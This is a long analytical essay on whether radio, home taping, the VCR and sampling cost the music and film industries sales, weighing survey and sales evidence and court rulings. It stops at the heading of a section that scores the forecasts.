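By the 1950s record companies were giving disc jockeys free records, which might suggest that radio helped record sales. Radio is a substitute for records if people listen to it instead of buying them, and a complement if hearing a song on the radio leads people to buy the record.

Radio can increase sales of the songs it plays while reducing record sales overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each buy ten records a year, and that three of the ten are of songs that stations will later play. Once radio arrives, they spend many evenings listening to it and buy only eight records each, but six of the eight are of songs they heard on the air. Sales of the broadcast songs have doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000, so every company with a song on the air can truthfully say that radio helped it, even though total sales have fallen by a fifth.

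In *Statement before the Committee on the Judiciary Regarding HR 848*, testimony on a bill to make American radio stations pay for recordings, Liebowitz calls this the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole. His example is a packed basketball game, where one spectator can see more by standing up, but nobody gains when the whole crowd stands. Payola, the bribing of disc jockeys by record companies, is therefore weak evidence that radio enlarges the market, because each company may only be paying to take sales from the others.

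Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, had looked for radio's effect on the whole record market in a 2004 paper. In 1921, the first full year of commercial radio, Americans spent almost $600 million on records, in 1983 dollars. Sales then fell by almost half during the early and mid 1920s, even though the economy was growing strongly. They held steady from 1926 to 1929 and collapsed in the Depression. He testified that the total fall was over 90% by 1932, which is far past the threshold for ruin. The paper reports a fall of over 90% between 1929 and 1933 alone, which would make the total about 95%.

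Liebowitz accepts that the Depression probably caused much of the later fall, but he doubts that it explains all of it. GDP fell by 26%, and record sales fell by more than three times as much. Cinema attendance also dropped, but it had recovered by 1935, while record sales did not begin to recover until 1938. Liebowitz found that between 1973 and 2000, album sales rose or fell by about 2% for each 1% change in income. If record buyers in the 1930s had responded in the same way, the Depression would have cut sales by about half. A large part of the loss would remain unexplained, though buyers who had lost their jobs may well have given up records more readily than buyers in the 1980s.

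The losses of the early 1920s are stronger evidence against radio because they came before the Depression. But their timing is a problem for Liebowitz's argument. The fall had already stopped by 1926, when only about a fifth of American households had a radio. Over the next three years the number of sets rose from 5 million to 9 million, yet record sales held up. Liebowitz's partial answer is that both products belonged mainly to better-off families, so the share of record buyers with a radio was probably well above a fifth. Better sound may also have helped sales, since companies began recording with microphones in the mid-1920s. *Depression and Consolidation 1925-1940*, a short history of the trade, gives price competition as another possible cause of the losses. By about 1920 more than 150 companies were making records or record players, and they were undercutting each other's prices.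 A price war can reduce the industry's revenue even if people buy as many records as before.

Sales began to climb in the late 1930s, partly because the economy improved and partly because jukeboxes needed new records every week or so. By 1950 revenue was a third higher than in 1921 after adjusting for inflation, although slightly lower per person, and a long boom began in 1955. Radio was in nearly every home by then, so it did not prevent a large record industry. Liebowitz used more recent evidence to try to determine whether the industry would have been even larger without radio.

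### Britain and 99 American cities

Britain looked like a good test because pop music came late to its radio stations. The BBC had a monopoly, and an agreement with the Musicians' Union limited the hours per week it could play records. In the mid-1960s pirate stations began broadcasting pop from ships off the coast. The government shut them down in 1967, the BBC promised a pop network of its own, and legal commercial stations followed in 1973. If airplay enlarges the market, British record sales should then have grown faster than American ones.

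Between 1973 and 2000, British album sales per person rose 2% less than American sales. After Liebowitz adjusted for slightly slower growth in British incomes, Britain came out about 4% ahead, a difference too small to mean much. As a share of GDP, British spending on records fell by about 13% relative to American spending. Liebowitz concluded that commercial radio had probably done a little harm, but he called the evidence weak.

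The test may be even weaker than that, because reliable British sales figures begin only in 1973, six years after the BBC promised its pop network, and so leave out what may have been the biggest change. Commercial stations also grew slowly and did not account for most listening until 1995. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that airplay greatly enlarges the market, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from a small loss.

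Liebowitz's third study compared changes in record sales and in radio listening across 99 American cities from 1998 to 2003, allowing for internet use, income, education and other differences. People tended to buy fewer records where they listened to more music radio. Listening to one hour less of music radio a day, about half the usual amount, was associated with buying about 0.75 more albums per person a year, an increase of almost 30%. The result was only borderline statistically significant, so a pattern this strong could fairly easily have arisen by chance.

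The broadcasters' association called the study "bogus" and hired another researcher, James Dertouzos. He also used data on 99 cities, for slightly different years, and found that radio increased record sales. Liebowitz thought the two methods were too similar to produce opposite answers, so one of them had probably made an error in the data. He suggested that they exchange data sets to find it. By his account, Dertouzos replied that the association was unwilling to release the data, and the two results were never reconciled.

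A data error may not be the only explanation. Liebowitz measured how long people listened, while Dertouzos counted how often stations played records. If the stations in one city cut their talk and played more songs per hour, listeners would discover more music without spending any more time away from their own records. That change would raise Dertouzos's measure but not Liebowitz's. Dertouzos's measure is therefore better suited to detecting whether radio complements records, and Liebowitz's to detecting whether it substitutes for them.

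Each man's results also suited one side of a dispute in Congress. Liebowitz said that nobody had commissioned or paid for his studies, and he offered to share his data, so there is reason to trust him somewhat more. But he was describing his opponent's work as well as his own, and a borderline result is too weak to settle the matter.

For record companies the verdict is "loss occurred but cause disputed". They lost far more than half of their sales within 15 years of the first commercial broadcasts, and had not recovered by the end of that period. Radio probably contributed. But the loss before the Depression was just under half, and the price war may have caused some of it.

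### Publishers and songwriters

People in the sheet-music trade agreed that radio was killing it, but hardly anyone gave figures. Variety, the main American entertainment paper, stated in *Society's Silly Pout* (1933) that radio had "literally annihilated the music publishing business". Time wrote that radio had "virtually plugged up" the old outlets for songs.

The proposed mechanism is plausible. Before radio, someone who liked a new song could hear it regularly only by buying the sheet music or a record. Once stations were playing it many times a day for free, listeners were tired of it before they got to the shop. One sheet-music counter manager told Variety that customers offered a hit would reply that it was already two or three weeks old.

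But estimates of how long a hit lasted varied. ASCAP said three months, and the shop manager said two or three weeks. A court pleading in the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1934) claimed that broadcasting could destroy a song's value within a few weeks of publication. Nobody seems to have measured how long hits lasted. A shorter life doesn't have to mean fewer sales, because a song that everyone hears in the same week may sell faster. If hits kept selling at the old rate of about 72,000 copies a month, a three-month hit would sell some 217,000 copies, a fall of about 80%. Testing the claim would require a sales figure for a hit of the radio age, which the newspaper's summary of the brochure doesn't give.

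Radio stations had to pay ASCAP for the songs they broadcast, which gave publishers new income, but the amount was small compared with earlier sheet music sales. In 1919 Woolworth's alone sold over $20 million worth of song sheets at shop prices. In 1932 ASCAP took in about $1.9 million from all sources, and after expenses it had less than $1.3 million to divide between publishers and songwriters. A publisher in ASCAP's top class received under $40,000 a year, according to Variety (1932). If sheet music sales had really collapsed, these fees could not have made up for the loss at the time.

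The verdict for sheet-music publishers is also "loss occurred but cause disputed", but with less confidence than for record companies, because the evidence for the size of the loss comes from the publishers themselves. The cause is disputed because the Depression hurt them too, and phonograph records had been competing with sheet music long before radio. The long-term decline is not in doubt. Timberg, in *The Antitrust Aspects of Merchandising Modern Music*, an article about a 1950 court judgment on ASCAP, wrote that film, radio and television had "supplanted the music sheet". Publishers who depended on selling paper could not survive that change, unlike those who also owned performance rights.

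Songwriters are harder to judge because they earned money from sheet music, records and performances, and radio affected all three. They lost sheet-music royalties, and for most of the 1930s they earned very little from records, but their performance fees rose. In a pamphlet from about 1940, the National Association of Broadcasters said that radio had paid ASCAP $26 million in 17 years, more than theatres, restaurants and cinemas combined. The broadcasters wanted to pay less, so they had a reason to stress how much they had already paid, but the increase is clear. A songwriter in ASCAP's top class received a little over $6,000 a year in 1932, when a Washington theatre musician who still had a job earned about $4,000.

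ASCAP's claim that composers were earning less may well have been true in 1933. But the summary of the brochure does not give the size of the drop, and without a total for all three kinds of income we can't tell whether the typical songwriter had lost half, so the verdict is "too vague to score". An average would also hide large differences, because ASCAP paid only its members, and composers had to be elected to join. A songwriter outside the society could lose sheet-music sales to radio and receive none of the fees.

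## Home taping and the count of lost sales

Radio let people hear a song for free when a station played it, but a cassette recorder let them keep it. By 1982 American record companies were telling Congress and the White House that home taping, the private copying of records and broadcasts onto blank cassettes, cost them up to $1 billion a year. The companies wanted the makers and importers of tapes and recorders to pay a royalty in compensation.

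Record companies could not count lost sales the way the musicians' union could count the jobs its members lost to sound film, so they counted copies and estimated how many had replaced a purchase. Their figure for the loss depended mostly on that estimate.

### From copies to losses

In July 1982 Walter Yetnikoff, the president of CBS Records, set out the case against home taping in a letter to an adviser of President Reagan. The letter is in the Reagan Library folder *Copyright (Audio and Video Issues) (5)*. Yetnikoff wrote that industry shipments had fallen from 727 million units in 1978 to 593 million in 1981, that companies had released 32% fewer new albums, and that in 1980 people had taped the equivalent of 455 million albums while the industry sold 491 million. He put record companies' losses at $800 million to $1 billion a year and said CBS had cut its spending on new artists from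 $22 million in 1979 to $14 million in 1981. If copyright law did not change, he wrote, "we could see a dramatic drying up of creative activity".

The figure of 455 million came from Warner Communications, which owned the Atlantic, Elektra and Warner Brothers labels. Its position paper of March 1982, in the Reagan Library's *Copyright (Audio and Video Issues) (2)*, estimated from interviews with more than 2,300 people that Americans had taped 251 million whole albums and about 2 billion single tracks in a year. Warner counted every ten tracks as an album, which added 204 million. It multiplied the total by $6.27, the median price people paid for an album, and arrived at $2.85 billion. Legitimate sales were between $3.3 billion and $3.68 billion.

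Warner called the $2.85 billion the "market value" of the copies, and its researchers accepted that not every copy was a lost sale. But the position paper compared it directly with the sales figure, and a hurried reader could easily have taken it for money the industry would otherwise have earned. That would be right only if people would have paid full price for everything they taped. The share of copies that replaced a purchase which would otherwise have been made is called the displacement rate, and the loss works out as follows:

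lost revenue = copies × displacement rate × price − any extra sales that taping produces

Warner made its own estimate of the displacement rate from a questionnaire it sent to a mail panel in late 1981. Of the 3,264 people who replied, 429 had taped music or other entertainment in the past year. Among those who had taped a complete album, 40% said they would have bought the last one they taped if they had been unable to record it. At that rate, 455 million copies would mean 182 million lost sales and $1.14 billion in lost revenue. For single tracks the figure was 35%, and using that rate for the single-track part of the total reduces the estimate to about 172 million lost sales.

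CBS estimated a similar loss, $800 million to $1 billion. At Warner's price per album, that equals 128 million to 159 million albums, or 28% to 35% of the copies. So in its main claim about lost revenue, the industry did not count every copy as a lost sale.

### What tapers said they would have bought

Warner's researchers acknowledged that consumers tend to overestimate how likely they are to buy something, and tried to compensate by counting everyone who skipped the question as a "no". The answers also varied between income groups. The rate for albums was 29% among people with family incomes under $10,000, 52% in the middle group and 38% among those with over $20,000. The survey, in the Reagan Library's *Copyright (Audio and Video Issues) (3)*, concluded that there is "no such thing as one 'replacement value'".

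The answers about single tracks can't be taken literally. Warner asked whether people would have bought the track or the album that contained it. If Americans had made a purchase for 35% of the 2 billion tracks they taped, they would have bought another 700 million records and tapes in 1980, when the whole industry shipped 684 million. Some of those purchases would have overlapped, since one album could replace several taped tracks. But many people probably also said they would have bought more music than they could afford.

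Someone who tapes 20 albums a year may honestly say of each that they would have bought it, but have money for only five. Asking about one album at a time doesn't reveal that limit. Warner also made an estimate based on people's budgets. Tapers had spent about $600 million on blank cassettes for music, and Warner assumed that without taping they would have spent it on records. That would have bought 96 million albums, a displacement rate of 21%. Warner described this estimate as a minimum.

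The survey figure could also be too low. It gave a person who had made one copy all year the same weight as a person who had made a hundred. If the heaviest tapers were also the most willing to pay, the true rate was higher than 40%. Some people may have been reluctant to admit that they taped to avoid paying. Others would not have bought the album they taped but might have bought a different one, which would also count as a lost sale.

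There was little evidence of what people did, as opposed to what they said. A legal memorandum sent with the CBS letter cites a report in the trade magazine Billboard about Japan, where more than 1,100 shops were renting out records by February 1982, mostly for customers to tape. Sales at nearby record shops had reportedly dropped by 30%. This suggests that taping could displace a lot of sales where records were cheap and easy to rent, but the figure covers only the shops near rental shops, where the loss was likely to be greatest.

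### A survey for Congress

By the mid-1980s Congress had heard several estimates of how home taping affected record sales, nearly all from companies with a stake in the answer. The results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. A survey for the electronics industry asked people whether they had ever discovered a performer through a taped album and then bought a record, and many said yes. A survey for the record companies gave people a card listing nine possible reasons for their latest purchase, and few chose hearing a home tape.

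The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that worked for Congress, produced *Copyright and Home Copying* (1989) after two congressional subcommittees asked for an independent study. In the autumn of 1988 its contractor interviewed 1,501 people aged ten and over, for 25 minutes on average. Interviewers said the survey was about audio and video equipment in general and did not mention that its main interest was copying. The contractor over-sampled people aged 15 to 29, then weighted the answers to match the population. Both industries had a say in the design, and the Office released the data so that others could check its work.

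Even actual purchases were hard to measure. The contractor first projected sales of 1.5 billion records, cassettes and CDs a year from what people remembered buying in the past month. The industry had shipped 762 million, so the contractor halved its estimate. If people cannot remember how many records they bought last month, their answers about what they would have bought in different circumstances should be trusted even less.

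The survey found that 41% of people had taped music in the past year, about twice the share in 1978 and 1979. The Office estimated that Americans made 578 million recordings a year from records, cassettes and CDs, and 439 million from radio and television, though one recording could be a single song or several albums. When people taped a whole album, 57% of them copied one they already owned, which displaces a sale only if they would otherwise have bought the album again. The most common reason for taping was to have a cassette to play in the car.

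To estimate the displacement rate, interviewers asked people three questions about their most recent copy from a record, cassette or CD. Of those who had made one, 57% thought they could have bought the same material. Of that group, 49% said they would have bought it if they had been unable to tape, and 77% of those purchases would have been in addition to their other purchases. Multiplying the three percentages gives a rate of about 22%. The last question accounts for limited budgets, which Warner's survey did not.

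The Office called 22% an upper bound, because market researchers typically find that at most half of the people who say they would buy something actually do. The Home Recording Rights Coalition, which lobbied for the freedom to tape, discounted the answers further and arrived at 5.4%. If tapers in 1980 behaved like those of 1988, the losses from Warner's 455 million copies, at $6.27 each, would be as follows.

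| Displacement rate | Where it comes from | Albums not sold | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Treating every copy as a lost sale | 455 million | $2.85 billion |
| 40% | Warner's survey | 182 million | $1.14 billion |
| 22% | Office of Technology Assessment, upper bound | 100 million | $630 million |
| 5.4% | Home Recording Rights Coalition | 25 million | $150 million |

None of these figures allows for sales that taping may have added. People who taped were better customers than people who didn't. Those who had bought music in the past year made 88% of the copies from records, cassettes and CDs. This doesn't show that taping led them to buy, since people who love music are likely to do more of both. Two other survey answers are better evidence of an effect on sales. Of the people who had bought music in the past year, 24% had heard the recording or the performer on a home tape before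 their latest purchase, slightly more than had heard the performer in concert. And 14% had expected to make a tape from that purchase, rising to 35% among those who bought a vinyl record. Some of them might not have paid for a record they could play only at home. The Office thought taping probably stimulated some sales, but it couldn't measure how many.

The study concluded that the survey could support almost any estimate of harm. For 1987, it calculated lost revenue under a dozen combinations of plausible assumptions, and the results ranged from $55 million to $1.98 billion, or 1% to 36% of the value of the industry's shipments. It concluded that more data would probably not narrow the range much, because the disagreement was about what people would have done if they had been unable to tape.

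The Office was more confident about the effects of a ban on taping, which it thought would harm consumers more than it helped record companies, at least in the short term. It put the net loss to society at $3.0 billion to $4.4 billion. That range relied on an economist's estimate that a home tape was worth $10.25 to the person who made it, which looks high given that the average album cost $7.80. But the conclusion would hold at a much lower value. Even with a displacement rate of 38%, consumers' losses would have equaled record companies' gains only if a tape was worth $2.88.

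### The slump and the compact disc

The most famous warning came from Britain, where the British Phonographic Industry, the record companies' trade body, took out half-page newspaper advertisements in the autumn of 1981 saying that home taping was "wiping out music". Dozens of artists signed them, including Elton John and Cliff Richard. The slogan soon became "Home taping is killing music, and it's illegal", and the companies printed it on record sleeves beside a cassette and crossbones. *'Home taping is killing music'*, Bottomley's history of these campaigns, also quotes Stan Cornyn, a Warner executive, who told American record dealers in 1982 that if taping continued there might be "precious little of our music left to tape at all".

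The sales figures come from the American trade association, as reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment. The fourth column shows them adjusted for inflation using the US consumer price index.

| Year | Units shipped | Value at list price | Value in 1988 dollars | CDs' share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 726 million | $4.13 billion | $7.5 billion | none |
| 1979 | 701 million | $3.69 billion | $6.0 billion | none |
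| 1981 | 635 million | $3.97 billion | $5.2 billion | none |
| 1982 | 578 million | $3.64 billion | $4.5 billion | none |
| 1984 | 680 million | $4.37 billion | $5.0 billion | 2% |
| 1986 | 618 million | $4.65 billion | $5.0 billion | 20% |
| 1988 | 762 million | $6.25 billion | $6.3 billion | 33% |

Sales did slump, although the 1981 total in these figures is well above the 593 million units that CBS reported. The industry lost 40% of its inflation-adjusted revenue between 1978 and 1982, though 1978 was a peak. Revenue fell another 14% after 1981, the last full year before the American warnings, but then recovered, and by 1988 it was 21% above its 1981 level. It reached its all-time peak in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service. In Liebowitz's comparison, British album sales per person grew almost as much as American ones over the longer term.

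Taping does not explain the timing of the slump very well. The share of Americans who taped was 21% in a 1978 survey and 22% in a 1979 one, yet revenue fell by a fifth between those years. Taping was also about equally common in 1982 and 1988, while revenue rose by 40%. It did spread quickly between 1979 and 1982, when revenue fell by a quarter, so it may have contributed then, but America also had a recession in those years.

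Widdows and McHugh (1984), in *Taxing Purchases of Home Tape Recorders and Supplies*, tried to separate these causes with a statistical model of record sales that included incomes, prices and employment. They found that economic and demographic changes explained much more of the slump than legislators had been led to believe. Yearly sales totals are weak evidence for such a model, and Widdows and McHugh called for more work before anyone imposed a tax. Their criticism of the industry's method is stronger than their estimate. A survey taken at one moment can show who tapes, but not whether a recession has reduced everyone's purchases. Bottomley lists other possible causes of the slump, including video games, cable television and poor-quality vinyl.

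Between 1978 and 1982 unit sales fell by only 20%, so about half of the lost revenue came from prices that failed to keep up with inflation. Alan Greenspan, then a consultant to the record companies and later chair of the Federal Reserve, blamed taping for part of the lag in prices. He estimated that competition from home tapes had held prices 5% lower in 1984 than they would otherwise have been, at a cost of $200 million. If he was right, taping also did damage that is not included in a count of displaced sales.

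The recovery doesn't prove that taping was harmless either, because much of the recovery came from the compact disc. CDs went on sale in America in 1983, at about twice the price of a record or cassette. Excluding CDs, shipments in 1988 were worth about $4.2 billion, less than at the bottom of the slump. That comparison exaggerates the contribution of CDs, since people who bought them would otherwise have bought some records and cassettes. But taping could have taken a tenth or a fifth of the market throughout the 1980s while CDs more than made up for the loss.

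The cassette also helped the industry. Shipments of pre-recorded cassettes rose from 61 million in 1978 to 450 million in 1988, when they brought in 54% of the industry's revenue. People played them on the same decks and in the same cars as the tapes they made at home.

Cornyn's prediction is "not borne out". The British slogan is "too vague to score", because "music" could mean record sales, songwriting or the playing of instruments. If it meant record sales, it was wrong. CBS's estimate of the annual loss was probably too high, since it exceeds the loss implied by the Office's upper bound. But even $1 billion was only about a quarter of the value of 1981 shipments, so as a warning of ruin the estimate is also "not borne out". Warner's $2.85 billion was a valuation of copies, not a prediction.

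Yetnikoff's prediction of a "drying up of creative activity" is too vague to test. Releases did fall sharply for a time, but the main American agency for song licences issued 25,380 first-time licences in 1988, up from 15,088 the year before. Warner had also warned that thousands of jobs would go, and the job losses were worse than one would expect from the sales figures. Greenspan told the Senate in 1985 that employment in the record industry had dropped from 29,000 in the late 1970s to under 19,000 in 1984. The industry lost about a third of its jobs, which is short of ruin, and some of those losses came before the warning.

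### The video recorder

The film studios made the same argument that year. In April 1982 Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, asked a House subcommittee for a royalty on video recorders and blank tapes. *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television*, a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reprints long passages of his testimony. Valenti said the video recorder was to film producers and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone". He warned that without protection the studios would "bleed and bleed and hemorrhage", and that the markets for films after their cinema run might collapse.

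Valenti started from a survey of 250 households with video recorders, which had taped 93 films in three days and kept 56 of them. He scaled up the 56 to a full year and to all 2.4 million households with a recorder, and gave the result as 6,537,216 films, worth $3.2 billion at $50 each. The printed number of films must be missing a digit, since the survey figures imply about 65 million, and only that number produces $3.2 billion. A more serious problem is that Valenti in effect set the displacement rate at 100%, assuming that every film kept on tape replaced a sale. The studios would have lost $3.2 billion only if the average household with a recorder would otherwise have bought 27 films a year and spent more than $1,300 on them.

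By 1986 Americans were spending $4.4 billion a year on buying and renting video cassettes, against $3.8 billion on cinema tickets, according to the website Film Fetish. The site gives no source, and the figures measure what customers spent, not what studios received, since rental shops kept part of the money. This market developed without the protection Valenti had asked for, because Congress had not imposed the royalty and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that people could tape broadcasts to watch later. The verdict is "not borne out", because a new market larger than the cinema box office is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

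The video recorder was a weaker substitute for what the studios sold than the cassette deck was for what the record companies sold. The Office of Technology Assessment found that people mostly taped television programmes to watch once, whereas 85% of those who copied a record, cassette or CD for themselves meant to keep the copy. Video recorders also played prerecorded films, so each one sold created another possible customer for the studios. In a 1982 leaflet, held in the same Reagan Library folder as Warner's position paper, lobbyists for the recorder's makers and users argued that it had already opened up a new market for the studios. These lobbyists were as self-interested as Valenti, but their forecast was more accurate than his.

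Valenti was still asking for help in September 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* (1986) reports that he told a Senate panel that unauthorised copying was "a deadly virus". This time he meant the copying of film cassettes by connecting two recorders. The studios now wanted to protect their cassette sales, a business that existed only because people had bought video recorders.

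## Sampling and the difference between lost control and lost income

Unlike people who taped an album to hear it again, hip-hop producers in the 1980s copied a few seconds of a record to make a different one. They used digital samplers, which measure a sound many thousands of times a second and store the measurements as numbers. A producer can then play the sound back at another speed or pitch, or repeat it throughout a song. The SP-1200, popular from 1987 onwards, could hold about ten seconds of sound.

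Few listeners would buy a rap record as a substitute for the soul record that supplied its drum beat. The displacement rate, the main issue in the taping dispute, is therefore probably close to zero for sampling, and the money at stake is mostly licence fees. Symphonic's *How to Clear a Sample* (2026), a music distributor's guide, explains that a producer needs permission from the owner of the recording and from everyone who controls the song, which can mean several writers, publishers and estates. A producer who hires musicians to replay the passage needs permission only for the song. The compulsory licence for new recordings of a song does not cover samples, so any of these owners can refuse or demand any fee.

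### Consent and income

A musician who complains about sampling may be objecting to lost control, because somebody used the work without asking, or forecasting lost income. Only the forecast can turn out to be wrong. One way to tell the two complaints apart is to ask whether the musician would still object if the sample had increased sales of the original.

Unpaid licence fees are harder to classify. Suppose a rapper uses a drum break without asking, the original sells as well as before, and the owner would have charged $5,000. The owner has lost $5,000 if the rapper would otherwise have paid, but nothing if the rapper would have dropped the sample. If the law allows the use for free, the owner was not entitled to a fee in the first place. So the size of the loss depends partly on whether the law required a licence, which the two sides disputed.

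Mark Volman of the Turtles, who sued the rap group De La Soul over a sample, said that sampling was only a longer word for theft. Sales figures could not refute that accusation. The Brooklyn group Stetsasonic, however, made a claim about income. Their 1988 song "Talkin' All That Jazz" answered the musician James Mtume, who had criticised sampling on the radio. They argued that James Brown had been old news until rappers sampled him, and that rap was bringing back records people would otherwise have forgotten. In the terms used for radio, they thought samples were complements to the original records.

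In "Caught, Can We Get a Witness?", from the same year, Public Enemy imagined being in court for stealing a beat. Lawsuits soon became a real danger for anyone who sampled.

### The American rulings

In 1991 Grand Upright Music sued Warner Brothers Records because the rapper Biz Markie had sampled Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)". Biz Markie's representatives had asked for permission, but the album came out without it. Judge Kevin Duffy, of the federal court in Manhattan, opened his opinion with the commandment against stealing, and in it he did not consider whether O'Sullivan had lost any sales. He ordered sales to stop and referred the matter to prosecutors, who brought no charges. After *Grand Upright*, record companies had good reason to clear every sample before release.

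In *Bridgeport v. Dimension Films* (2005), the group N.W.A had taken two seconds of guitar from a Funkadelic record, lowered the pitch and looped it. Copyright law normally ignores trivial copying. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Nashville, held that this exception does not apply to recordings, so even the smallest sample needs a licence.

The judges also predicted that the rule would not significantly stifle creativity. They thought the market would keep prices reasonable, because no owner could charge more for a sample than it would cost to replay the passage in a studio.

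In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to follow *Bridgeport*. In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone*, a case about a 0.23-second horn note in Madonna's "Vogue", the court held that trivial copying of a recording is as lawful as trivial copying of a song. A sample can therefore need a licence in Nashville but not in Los Angeles. Record companies sell in both places, so they have a reason to obey the stricter rule.

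Samplers in America can also claim fair use, a defence that lets people reuse a work without permission in some circumstances. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use. Bedi and Schuster (2023), in *Measuring Fair Use's Market Effect*, explain that judges weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the original. Samplers have a better claim if their samples raise sales of the originals.

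### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

Germany's longest sampling dispute concerns two seconds of percussion from "Metall auf Metall", which the electronic band Kraftwerk released in 1977. The producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas looped it under "Nur mir", a 1997 song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur, and Kraftwerk's founders sued.

In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that the sample in "Nur mir" infringed Kraftwerk's rights only after a 2001 EU copyright directive began to apply (Jütte and Priora, 2020, *The end of a legal franchise*). On 7 June 2021 Germany introduced an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, and the courts had to decide whether the song was a pastiche.

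In April 2026, the EU's highest court defined a pastiche as a work that evokes an existing one, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its protected elements in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'*, 2026). Sampling can qualify even if the musician did not intend a pastiche, as long as someone who knows the original would recognise one. Concealed imitation and plagiarism do not qualify.

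On 3 September 2026 the German court applied this test and found for Pelham. According to the headnotes in *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (Beckmann, 2026), an owner who loses on copyright cannot normally win by suing for unfair competition instead. The case continues over damages for the period before the 2021 reform. In *Kraftwerk sample saga heads to next chapter after German copyright ruling*, Preiss (2026) expected a decision on these by the end of the year.

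Under these rulings, the same two-second sample did not infringe before the directive, infringed for almost 20 years after it, and became lawful again in 2021. Legislation caused both changes, and neither depended on a change in Kraftwerk's sales. Ralf Hütter, Kraftwerk's surviving founder, also complains mainly about control. *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports his regret that the courts had still not clarified when borrowing becomes an artistic dialogue and when it is illegal.

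The German record companies' association did warn of financial harm. Its chairman, Florian Drücke, said the idea of artistic dialogue could become a free pass for unlicensed sampling and could disrupt or even undermine commercial partnerships.

### What a sample does to the original's sales

Mike Schuster, a patent attorney who became a law professor, first tested this on *All Day*, an album that Gregg Gillis released under the name Girl Talk and that sampled more than 350 songs without authorisation. The abstract in RealClearPolicy's *Music Sampling Boosts Sales* (2013) reports that the sampled songs sold better in the year after *All Day* than in the year before, with 92.5% statistical significance. If *All Day* had made no difference, a result this strong would still turn up about 7.5% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The study also covers only one album,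 as TorrentFreak's *Getting Sampled by Girl Talk Boosts Sales, Research Finds* points out. Because it compares sales before and after the release, something else that changed that year could also explain the increase.

A second study, *Sampling Increases Music Sales* (Schuster, Mitchell and Brown, 2018), used more data and a stronger design. It tracked sales of the songs sampled in 450 American hits from 2006 to 2015. It compared each older song's sales with that same song's sales at other times, so lasting differences between songs could not distort the result. Sales rose after the new song entered the chart, and the gain peaked eight weeks later. In the first five weeks, sales were 17.7% higher if the sample ran all the way through the new song, 9.1% higher if it included lyrics, and 8.1% higher if the new song belonged to a different genre. The published version reported that the overall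 increase was statistically significant at the 99.99% level.

The increase is well established but small. A sampled song could expect about $1,264 in extra revenue over 20 weeks, or fewer than 1,300 downloads at a dollar each. An owner who could have charged more than that for the sample, but gave it away hoping for free advertising, would have lost money over those weeks. An owner who licenses the sample can have both the fee and the extra sales. Schuster and colleagues' advice that record companies let people sample for free therefore makes financial sense mainly where a fee would have put the sampler off.

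The study also covers only samples used in hits, and most records are not hits. In experiments, Bedi and Schuster varied what they told people about songs that used samples. When people thought badly of the new song, they also thought less of the song it had sampled. The experiments measured opinions, not purchases, but they are a reason to doubt that the average sample helps the original as much as a sample in a hit does.

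Schuster and colleagues accept that courts must consider lost licence fees as well as lost sales. But they argue that much of the licensing market exists only because companies frightened by bad rulings bought licences they did not need. If they are right, a court that counts those fees as lost income is treating the companies' caution as proof of harm. Their argument depends on unlicensed sampling having been lawful, and sales data can't determine whether it was.

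### The cost of clearing two albums

Hip-hop artists and scholars who opposed mandatory clearance predicted that it would end sample-based music. The best-known evidence comes from *Creative License* (McLeod and DiCola, 2011), a book based on interviews with more than 100 musicians, managers, lawyers and others. *Creative License* estimates what it would cost, at recent prices, to license every sample on two sample-heavy albums, Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990) and the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989).

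Willey (2014), in a submission to the U.S. Copyright Office, cites calculations that Public Enemy would have lost $4.47 on every copy sold and the Beastie Boys $7.87. The Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* has sold about 2.5 million copies, according to Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive*, so the total loss on that album would have been nearly $20 million.

Nobody would have lost that money, because no company would have released an album on those terms. The producers would have used fewer samples or replayed some of them. The estimates show that the albums could not have been released commercially in the form people know, which is close to what the critics of clearance claimed. But Willey notes that too many factors are involved for anyone to predict such costs accurately.

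Costs mount up because each owner bargains separately. Suppose a track uses five samples and so needs at least ten permissions. If each owner wants 15% of the income, together they want at least 150%. They would all be better off accepting less, but no owner gains by doing so first. The risk of refusal also grows with each permission needed. If each of ten owners would agree 90% of the time, independently of the others, the producer would get all ten permissions only about 35% of the time.

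Old albums had the same problem when streaming made it necessary to clear their samples again. De La Soul's 1989 debut, *3 Feet High and Rising*, stayed off streaming services for years while the group and its former label disagreed over who should pay for uncleared samples. Fordham IPLJ's *If We Want Good Music We Need to Let People Sample Freely* (2023) reports that the group had to re-record several songs because the owners of some samples "couldn't or wouldn't clear them". When Mac Miller's 2014 mixtape *Faces* reached streaming services in 2021, many of its samples were missing.

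Albums dense with samples were still possible, though. The Avalanches' *Since I Left You* (2000) has more than 3,500 samples, according to The Music Network, and a clearance specialist had to negotiate terms for them.

### Session musicians

The fear that samples would displace players rested on the same reasoning as Petrillo's case against records. A drummer paid for one session could be heard on hundreds of later records without another day's work. Clyde Stubblefield's drumming on James Brown's "Funky Drummer" is among the most sampled passages ever recorded. He owned no part of the song or the recording, so he had no right to refuse a sample or charge for one.

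Whether he and others lost work depends on what producers would have done without samplers. In the American University Business Law Review, Horstman quotes Hank Shocklee, who produced Public Enemy, as recalling that in the beginning "we couldn't afford to have a guitar player come in". On that account, most early samples displaced no musicians. But Shocklee had an obvious interest in saying this, and producers with bigger budgets could have hired a band. Horstman adds that hiring a player today would probably cost less than licensing a sample. If so, strict clearance rules may have sent some work back to session musicians.

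### Scoring the forecasts

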